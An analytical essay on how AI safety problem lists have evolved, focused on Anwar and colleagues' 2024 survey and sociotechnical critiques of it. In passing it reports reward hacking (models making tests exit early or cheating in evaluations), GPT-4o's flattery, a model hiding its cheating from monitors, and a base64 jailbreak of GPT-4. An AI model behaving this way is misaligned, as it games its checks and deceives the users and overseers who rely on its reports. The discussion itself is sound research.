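| Kenton and colleagues | Misspecified data | Pretraining |
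| | Deception and manipulation by the system | Agents |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Discrimination, exclusion and toxic language | Trustworthiness; pretraining |
| | Information hazards | Trustworthiness, under privacy |
| | Misinformation | Trustworthiness; misuse |
| | Malicious uses | Misuse |
| | Harms from conversation | Trustworthiness, under overreliance |
| | Automation and unequal access | Economic effects |
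| | Environmental damage | None |

The survey treats reward hacking as a risk of agents, though chatbots do it too. GPT-4o, for example, raised its user ratings through flattery, without using tools or making plans. Anwar and colleagues leave the details of RLHF to the 2023 survey, which may be why reward hacking has no heading of its own. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) also discusses reward hacking under "Agentic Alignment", along with power-seeking. That survey and Anwar and colleagues' both draw on the same 2023 paper by Ngo and colleagues, so their agreement is not fully independent.

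The meaning of "scalable oversight" changed. In the office robot example, people know whether a phone is theirs, and the only difficulty is that the robot can't ask them all the time. By 2021, Kenton and colleagues were writing about tasks that people can't evaluate without help. Asking people more often doesn't help with such tasks, as the study of errors in summaries suggested.

Distributional shift changed in a different way. The cleaning robot faced a factory it had never seen, whereas the important gap for a language model is often between two stages of its own training. Developers pretrain it on text about almost everything, then finetune it on a much narrower selection. GPT-4, for instance, learned in pretraining to read base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Its safety finetuning did not carry over to requests written in base64, and researchers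 used such requests to get around the model's refusals.

None of the 18 challenges covers safe exploration, probably because exploration was harmless in the usual training of a chatbot. During RLHF the reward model scores most of the answers, so even a terrible one may never reach anyone it could hurt. A robot learning to use a wet mop, however, can do damage while it explores. Parts of the problem still appear in the discussion of agents, where Anwar and colleagues ask how to make agents act more conservatively when an action could have a large effect, and how to test them in closed environments.

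### Why understanding became a category

The builder of a cleaning robot may not foresee how it will clean but knows what it is for, and the robot's skills come mostly from training for that job. The same was true of early machine learning models. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model trained on pictures of handwritten digits can do little more than classify them.

Language models are pretrained to predict text. Nobody specifies which abilities should result, so a developer can fully achieve this objective and still end up with a model that explains how to make a weapon. Under the 2016 list's categories, the cause could be a wrong objective or poorly chosen training data. Kenton and colleagues mainly blame the data. Both diagnoses are reasonable, but a developer can't use either to determine what else the model has learned. This is why the 2024 survey needs to cover questions about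 capabilities, scale and reasoning before methods.

According to Anwar and colleagues, current safety finetuning can suppress an unwanted ability only if someone knows about it. An unknown ability stays in the model, and attackers may find it before the developer does. For example, before researchers used base64 against GPT-4, its developer had little reason to treat the ability to read base64 as a danger.

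Developers also can't count on further training to remove such abilities from a model. Neural networks often forget old skills when they learn new ones, a longstanding problem for engineers, but pretrained language models resist forgetting. Anwar and colleagues suggest that compressing a model might help. GPT-4 Turbo, which they describe as a compressed version of GPT-4, was considerably worse than GPT-4 at reading text in cipher. But compression doesn't target particular abilities, so it might remove a useful one and leave a dangerous one.

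The definition of alignment changed along with the systems. Kenton and colleagues describe two ways of dividing the problem. In one, designers define an objective and then optimise it, which fits the 2016 list well. In the other, they get a system to try to do what people want, and separately make it good at doing so. Anwar and colleagues use a definition of the second kind, which suits a model that has no complete written objective. However, "trying" is much harder to measure than a score, and Kenton and colleagues knew of no mathematical definition of it.

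Hendrycks and colleagues had described unknown abilities as a safety problem in 2021, before Anwar and colleagues did. They noted that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without explicit training in it. They also mentioned an image generator that produced markedly better results when users added "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to video game software, which users discovered only after the system's release. They urged large research groups to scan their models for hazardous abilities. Unknown abilities were one of several topics under monitoring in 2021 and had become a large part of a category with 68 questions by 2024.

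### How much of the survey is new

At least five of the 18 challenges match no heading in the four earlier lists: in-context learning, reasoning, groups of agents, the trade-off between safety and performance, and governance. Of these five, only in-context learning and reasoning are closely tied to language models. The other three would arise with other kinds of AI as well, and other people had already written about some of them. For example, Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda deals with safety when several parties have different interests.

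In-context learning is arguably the newest of the challenges. The cleaning robot's designer chooses its task before training, and the people in the office can't teach it another one by talking to it. Users and attackers can give a language model a new task at any time by writing a prompt, so its designer no longer chooses all of its tasks. None of the five problems from 2016 covers this.

Several other new problems appear under familiar headings. Attackers were fooling image classifiers long before jailbreaks existed, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already asked researchers to study attacks that don't rely on tiny, invisible changes to the input. Jailbreaks are largely attacks of that kind in text. Prompt injection is less familiar, because it depends on a model that reads its instructions and its data as one stream. Evaluation also includes both old and new problems. Judging difficult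 work is an old problem, but the problem of models having already seen the test questions comes mostly from training on web text.

Other problems are older ones restated for language models. Anwar and colleagues warn that instructions in ordinary language leave out most of what people care about. An agent told to clear an inbox by Monday may delete an unread contract, an unwanted side effect like the robot's broken vase. Anwar and colleagues cite the 2016 paper here, and both papers connect the difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle about how to tell a reasoning system what an action should leave unchanged. Unlike the robot, a language agent can address the problem by asking which emails matter. The penalty on change carries over less easily, because it is unclear whether deleting one email changes an inbox more or less than sending one.

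Anwar and colleagues' claim of novelty is too strong if it refers to the list of challenges as a whole, but about right for many of the problems within them. This is a stricter test than they set themselves, since they say only that the individual works they name leave these problems out. They don't name the list of social harms, but they do name the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, which already contained backdoors, unexpected abilities and models that evade monitoring.

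### Old problems in new agents

Reward hacking returned in nearly its 2016 form when developers began training models by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. The designer again writes an objective, such as "all the tests pass", and the model searches for an easy way to meet it. The OpenAI model that made programs exit before their tests ran behaved much like a robot that covers a mess to avoid seeing it. That case and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests are strong evidence that the old problem applies to language models, though neither shows how often it happens in ordinary use.

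The 2021 list was nearly right about what happens when developers try to stop this. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that agents might learn to hide their behaviour from monitors because doing so benefits them. Their examples were simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected a test, and Volkswagen cars that evaded emissions tests. The OpenAI model that learned to cheat without mentioning it is a similar case.

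None of the earlier lists predicted how far misbehavior could spread. In Anthropic's experiment, it spread well beyond the coding tasks on which the model had learned to cheat. There is no obvious reason for a cleaning robot that hides a mess to start lying to its owner, but a language model may generalize this way if it has learned from human text that people who cheat at one thing also do other bad things. The role of apparent intent in the experiments with insecure code supports this explanation. "Distributional shift" is a fair name for what happened, but the 2016 explanation, that a system makes poor decisions because its surroundings are unfamiliar, doesn't account for it.

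The evidence on side effects in the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues is weaker. The survey cites Ruan and colleagues (2023), who found that agents filled gaps in their instructions with unwarranted assumptions and then took risky actions. They used a language model to imitate the tools and their effects, which makes it easy to test many situations, but real software may behave differently.

Safe exploration also becomes relevant again when developers train agents with tools. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. In a closed copy of a computer system, a bad experiment wastes a few minutes of computing time. With access to real files or the internet, the agent could delete someone's work or attack someone's server before training has taught it not to. A closed copy protects people only if the agent can't reach anything outside it, and Anwar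 and colleagues point out that realistic copies take a long time to build.

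## What it means to count social questions as part of alignment

Unlike the 2016 list, the survey by Anwar and colleagues devotes five of its 18 challenges to social questions, although its title mentions only alignment and safety. Only one of the five, trustworthiness, clearly fits the survey's own definitions of those terms.

### What the definitions cover

In their survey, Anwar and colleagues define an aligned model as one that tries to do what its developer intends, and a safe model as one that is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This definition of safety leaves out intentional harm, yet they include misuse among the challenges. For the challenge about values, they have to drop the developer's intent as the standard, because it can't be used to judge whether the developer intends the right thing.

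| Challenge | Is it about following the developer's intent? | Is it about unplanned harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Values | No, it is about what the developer should intend | Only if the choice of values has effects nobody planned |
| Misuse | Only if the developer meant the model to refuse | Mostly not, because the person misusing the model plans the harm |
| Trustworthiness | Partly, if the developer meant the model to be fair and accurate | Yes |
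| Economic effects | No | Partly: an employer plans to replace staff, but nobody plans a general fall in wages |
| Governance | No | Not directly; it is a way of preventing harm |

The survey therefore includes most of the social questions by using "safety" in a looser sense than the one it defines, and it includes the question of values by using "alignment" in a wider sense.

This matters if anyone uses the definitions to judge a product. Suppose a developer sells insurers an assistant that settles claims for damage to homes. The developer intends it to tell no lies, obey the law and settle each claim for the least the customer will accept. A customer whose kitchen has flooded could claim $9,000, but she doesn't know that her policy covers the floor. The assistant offers $6,000 and she accepts. An auditor who applied both definitions literally would call the assistant aligned, because it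 did what its developer intended, and wouldn't count her loss against its safety, because the developer intended that too.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that alignment in their sense doesn't directly concern a system's effects on the world, or conflicts between developers and other people, which they call a very important issue. Without the word "unplanned", the definition of safety would cover the insurance customer and the victims of scams. But it would also count every weapon that worked as designed as unsafe, and people would have to agree on what a harm is, which the survey leaves open.

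### If every technical problem were solved

According to Anwar and colleagues, the social challenges would persist even if researchers solved all the technical ones. Suppose, for example, that the insurance assistant always does exactly what its developer intends, and no attacker can make it do anything else.

The challenge about values remains entirely unsolved. The customer still loses $3,000, and the developer's choice matters more than before because the assistant now always carries it out, whereas a model that followed instructions less reliably might have mentioned the floor by accident.

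If alignment means doing what the developer intends, fewer problems count only as misuse. A jailbreak that gets an assistant to help with fraud is also an alignment failure if the developer intended it to refuse. But misuse remains possible when the assistant can't tell an honest customer from a fraudster, since both might ask the same question about how to describe water damage on an insurance claim. A developer can also intend harm, and if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, whoever retrains it becomes its next developer.

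The trustworthiness challenge probably shrinks the most, if the developer wants the assistant to be fair, accurate and discreet. Invented facts, uneven performance and leaks of private information would be failures to do what the developer intended. Some overreliance would remain, because the customer treated accurate statements as complete advice and could do the same with a perfectly obedient model.

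The economic challenge might well grow as AI assistants become more reliable, because an insurer with a perfectly reliable assistant has little reason to keep the people who check its claims.

Of the sociotechnical challenges, governance would change most in character if the scientific and methodological ones were solved. Anwar and colleagues count missing scientific knowledge and technical tools among the obstacles to good regulation, and regulators would then have both. Competition would also do less damage if researchers had found ways to make models safe without reducing their performance, since developers would gain nothing by skipping safety work. Lobbying, international disagreement and disputes over liability would remain.

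The claim is right in that none of the five challenges would disappear, but at least two would become much smaller. Some of the remaining work, such as watermarking, would be technical even though it is in the social category.

### Keeping "alignment" narrow

Anwar and colleagues take their definition of alignment from Christiano's 2018 blog post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which compares an aligned system with a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they think their employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but still aligned. By the same reasoning, a model that tries to respect a community's customs and gets them wrong is aligned but lacks knowledge.

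Christiano prefers this definition because a wider one would include many problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need totally different techniques. He calls a wider definition defensible and has no strong view on which problem should be called "alignment". He insists only that researchers need some term for this one, to distinguish it from problems such as understanding what humans want. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that AI could also go badly in other ways. So someone can hold the narrow view and still think that jobs, misuse and regulation matter greatly.

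A stronger argument, which Christiano doesn't make in the post, is that a word covering everything doesn't help anyone choose what to research. If alignment included fair wages, a student who decided to work on alignment would still have no idea what to do next. This worry about the word is reasonable, but it applies much less to the survey, because the questions under its broad headings are specific enough for a student to choose one.

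Christiano's point about techniques is easier to check. It holds for economic effects, which researchers study using payroll records and labour economics, and most of what they learn won't help anyone train a model. It holds much less well for values, because the way developers fit a reward model also determines whose preferences take priority. A researcher who worked only on the learning would still be making that choice, perhaps without noticing.

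Even the narrow definition requires a decision about whose intent counts. Christiano means the operator, the person or organisation running the system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that Anwar and colleagues cite, refers to the user's intentions. Anwar and colleagues choose the developer. The insurance assistant is aligned with its operator, the insurer, but misaligned with its user, the customer, and better training cannot change that unless one of them wants something different.

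### Counting users and society

Some researchers would count these conflicts as part of alignment. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in a 2020 article, "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment", that the technical and moral sides of the problem are connected. He thought the aim should be to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to discover one true morality. Anwar and colleagues cite him when they ask what values, and whose, a model should follow.

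"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants", a 2024 report with Gabriel as first author, describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them to the detriment of another. By this definition the insurance assistant is misaligned, because it serves the developer and its client in a way that harms the customer. An assistant that helped customers exaggerate their claims would also be misaligned, because other customers would then pay higher premiums.

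This matches what most people would say about the flooded kitchen. The difficulty is the word "disproportionately". The customer's case is easy because her policy sets out what she can claim. It is much harder to decide whether an insurer should charge more in poor districts where burglary is common. A developer can test whether the assistant follows its instructions on this, but can't test whether the instructions are fair until somebody has decided what fairness requires.

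*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) answers this difficulty with a procedure. It draws on science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other, and describes every technological system as inherently political. On this view, making a system safe for everyone it affects takes public deliberation and continuing participation by citizens. The paper proposes formal ways for people to object before, during and after the choice of values. A customers' panel could then challenge the instruction to pay as little as possible, and challenge it again if the harm became visible only in use.

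Such a procedure needs someone with the authority to carry out its results, and a panel set up by the insurer may not have that authority. The wide definition also makes "aligned" a much bigger claim for a company to advertise. The developer would be claiming to treat society fairly, which its engineers cannot certify, rather than only that its product follows its intentions. But the narrow definition protects only readers who know it, and most people who hear that an assistant is aligned will probably assume that it is on their side.

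### Social questions inside every technical problem

Other critics focus less on the definition of alignment than on the decision to give social questions their own section. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and said that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also noted reports that big AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

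Anwar and colleagues cite the editorial for the view that models are inseparable from society, one of their two criteria for the social category. They also thank Seth Lazar for feedback on a draft. But Lazar and Nelson were writing about AI safety in general, so their argument applies equally to the 13 technical challenges.

Dobbe (2025) set out the argument in more detail in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He was responding to the International AI Safety Report, published by 96 experts in January 2025, rather than to the survey. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt for decades with accidents in systems that depend on software. This discipline treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and working procedures, so even a reliable model can't be safe on its own.

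Dobbe argues that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority.

Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, he adds that reliability and safety can even conflict. Suppose the insurance assistant handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. The staff don't trust it, so they check every claim carefully and catch 90 of the errors, leaving 10. A better version then gets only 20 wrong, but the staff relax and catch only four, so the number of wrong payments rises to 16. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone who studied only the model, or only the staff, would miss the problem.

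Anwar and colleagues also cite Leveson as the source of their definition of safety, so they and Dobbe largely agree that safety depends on how people deploy and use a system. They disagree about what research this calls for, since Anwar and colleagues treat most of their challenges as problems with models.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested the 2016 list against real failures. They matched three of its problems with actual products and looked at what had gone wrong:

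- **Safe exploration:** in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was distracted by a phone. Uber had a safeguard, since managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but they rarely did. Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".
- **Negative side effects:** Netflix exposed customers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. The threat to privacy was clear, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been so willing to compromise without the law. On the 2016 list, a side effect is something the designer didn't intend.
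- **Scalable oversight:** a cancer hospital in Houston invested $62 million in an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed how doctors treated lung cancer, on the evidence of only four lung cancer patients, the system did not adapt. The project ended before any doctor had enough confidence to use it on patients.

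They also discuss a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Being able to interrupt a machine is a standard technical remedy, and the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment. But he had come to rely on it and wasn't ready to act.

These cases are good evidence that a technical safeguard can fail because of how people use it, but much weaker evidence against technical work. If Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian, the car could have stopped, however careless the managers were. Raji and Dobbe also chose the cases to illustrate their argument, and none involves a language model.

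GPT-4o's flattery is a more relevant example because OpenAI released the update that caused it despite some testers' doubts. A better test might have helped, but so might a rule for handling such doubts.

Dobbe also applies the argument to RLHF. In a 2024 critique of the method, he, Dahlgren Lindström and others discuss conflicts between its aims, such as when a chatbot becomes more pleasant to use but also more deceptive. In his 2025 response, he writes that RLHF may make a model more reliable but can't by itself support a claim that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues would probably agree, since they wanted companies to combine RLHF with other safeguards and outside audits.

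His most radical conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that people can only say what safety requires once they know where they will use a system, and a general-purpose model has no single setting. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler systems built for the job. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software to calculate doses, but a less convincing reason to give up on making general models safer. A backdoor that leaks private data is dangerous in a bank, a school or a clinic, and reforming the bank's management would not remove it. A developer can usefully look for it before knowing who the customers are.

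*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) continues this line of criticism. It draws lessons from earlier disasters and classes alignment and finetuning as work on components. It also criticizes audits and documentation that focus on models, calling them "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". This seriously challenges both main surveys, because they count audits among their remedies. The paper recommends senior safety staff, rewards for people who habitually look for faults, and honest reviews after near misses, but AI companies would need to test those measures too.

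### What the authors concede

Anwar and colleagues accept much of this criticism in their section on limitations. They admit that they focus mainly on technical challenges and favour the aspects of social problems that research could address. They say that putting social issues in a separate section hides their connections to technical ones, and that an alternative would have been to discuss them alongside every aspect of work on language models. They kept the section separate to make the document easier to navigate.

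The survey also warns that technical work not grounded in its social setting can produce irrelevant solutions, or even serious harm. But its advice to read the challenges in any order makes this warning easy to miss. Someone studying jailbreaks could follow that advice and never reach the section about who decides what a model should refuse, although every jailbreak experiment depends on such a decision.

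The count of 13 "fully technical" challenges looks too high. Filtering pretraining data, for example, requires a judgement about which text is harmful. The challenge about safety and performance includes deciding how much usefulness to give up for safety. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide which balance is best.

Still, the separate section is useful because it lists the fields that each social challenge needs, so an economist can find relevant questions in minutes. Most economists would never have found those questions if they had been scattered over 100 pages about transformers and finetuning. Adding a paragraph to each technical challenge about its social side, with a reference to the later section, would have kept most of this benefit and answered part of the criticism.

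### Experts and evidence

How a survey classifies a problem affects who seems qualified to work on it. Anwar and colleagues define their social category partly by its need for expertise from outside AI, which suggests that AI researchers can handle the other 13 challenges with little outside help.

One response is to train AI researchers differently. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) asks people working on AI safety, fairness and human supervision of machines to look out for "abstraction traps", the mistakes they make when they treat a social situation as a purely technical problem. It describes this as a first step and says researchers should also learn to anticipate social risks, because their tools are interventions in society. It is hard to say how much of this training computer scientists would need before they could work without sociologists.

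If social questions are part of every challenge, the people a system affects may also have relevant expertise. An insurance customer who knows nothing about reward models may still know, after three rejected claims, that the insurer's AI assistant stops asking about damage once she has given one cause. Its developer may not have thought to test for this.

The choice also affects what counts as evidence. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to check their theories of safety against real cases, much as accident investigators do. For the insurance assistant, the evidence would include its error rate on a benchmark, but also complaints, interviews with staff and records of who overruled the assistant and when. Such field evidence shows how people use a system, but it is slow to collect and hard to compare between products, and most of it doesn't exist until the developer releases the product. There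 are no cases to study for a disaster that has never happened, such as an attack with a pathogen designed by a model, so researchers have little choice but to rely on theory, simulations and studies of similar events.

### Responsibility and politics

The survey covers both jailbreaks and misuse, and the choice of label can shift the blame for a failure. If someone tricks a model into giving dangerous advice, calling it a jailbreak directs attention to the developer's defences, and calling it misuse, to the person who asked.

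Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report for discussing malfunctions in terms of what users intended. Ordinary users can't be expected to notice a fault built into a system. Once developers know about the fault, they can foresee the harm it will cause, and he argues that those who build and deploy the system should prevent that harm. He warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which people with little control over a machine take the blame when it fails.

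Whether "overreliance" is a fair description depends on the user. The survey's example is a lawyer who cited a case that ChatGPT had invented, and the term fits because lawyers have a professional duty to check citations. A tenant who lost her home after relying on false information from ChatGPT about eviction law would have had no such duty, and perhaps no way to check. Calling this overreliance would wrongly blame her, since the developer already knew that its model made things up.

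Counting social questions as part of alignment also risks treating a political dispute as an engineering task. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* gives the example of restrictions on the supply of advanced chips, which supporters can present as a safety measure because they limit who can build powerful systems. But tension with China might increase the danger from AI as much as reduce it, and people overlook that political trade-off when they treat the restrictions simply as a matter of safety.

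Anwar and colleagues ask whether researchers can design ways to choose a model's values that are systematically fair and just (question 138). Curtis, Iyer and colleagues are more cautious about formal methods in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025). They support research on combining people's preferences but say that formal methods can't determine who should have a say, how to measure what people want or which way of combining their answers is right. They therefore want to pair these methods with institutions where people can negotiate, and to give public deliberation real power over decisions about AI.

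The dispute over the insurance assistant is whether an insurer may pay a customer less than her policy allows because she doesn't know her rights. Researchers could measure how often this happens and how much customers lose. But the decision belongs to legislators and courts, and a developer who trained the assistant on a survey of public opinion would only be taking that decision away from them.

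### Effects on later agendas

Curtis and colleagues seem at first to have continued the survey's work. Their agenda contains 15 proposals, grouped under governance, understanding AI systems and improving AI's effects on society. Unlike the survey, the agenda mixes social and technical work. The group on understanding AI systems, for example, includes interpretability, the evaluation of reward models and the study of AI accidents in their social setting. Critics of a separate sociotechnical section would want roughly this arrangement.

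But the agenda doesn't show that the survey influenced anyone. Curtis and colleagues posted it in March 2025, but its ideas came from discussions in 2023, before the survey appeared, mostly at a workshop in Berkeley. David Krueger, the survey's last author, also co-wrote the agenda, so any similarities may just reflect his views. The agenda also has a bias that Anwar and colleagues admit to in their own work. Curtis and colleagues left out proposals that didn't involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured, although these might do more good than another study.

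In November 2023, five months before the survey, a meeting at Stanford had already brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency, as Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, a co-host, participants were already planning more events to develop the subject.

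Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They argue that focusing on existential risk, the danger of AI destroying humanity or its future, can put off people who work on safety for other reasons. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it can't show what the open-problem survey changed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also co-wrote that survey.

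Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is more useful as a picture of the field just before the survey. They mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and the largest cluster was about people, health and society, including trust and accountability. They interpret this cluster as the motivations and concerns behind the research. Yet the eight types of risk they found in the papers were nearly all technical. The most common was noisy or unusual data, and none was about jobs or regulation. Many researchers apparently gave social reasons for studying technical problems.

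The method may exaggerate this contrast. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh adapted their risk types from a list by DeepMind and searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which favours papers on robustness. A search for "accountability" or "labour" would have found different papers.

The survey's clearest influence was on the 2025 Singapore Consensus, whose committee drew on it but did not adopt its social category as a whole.
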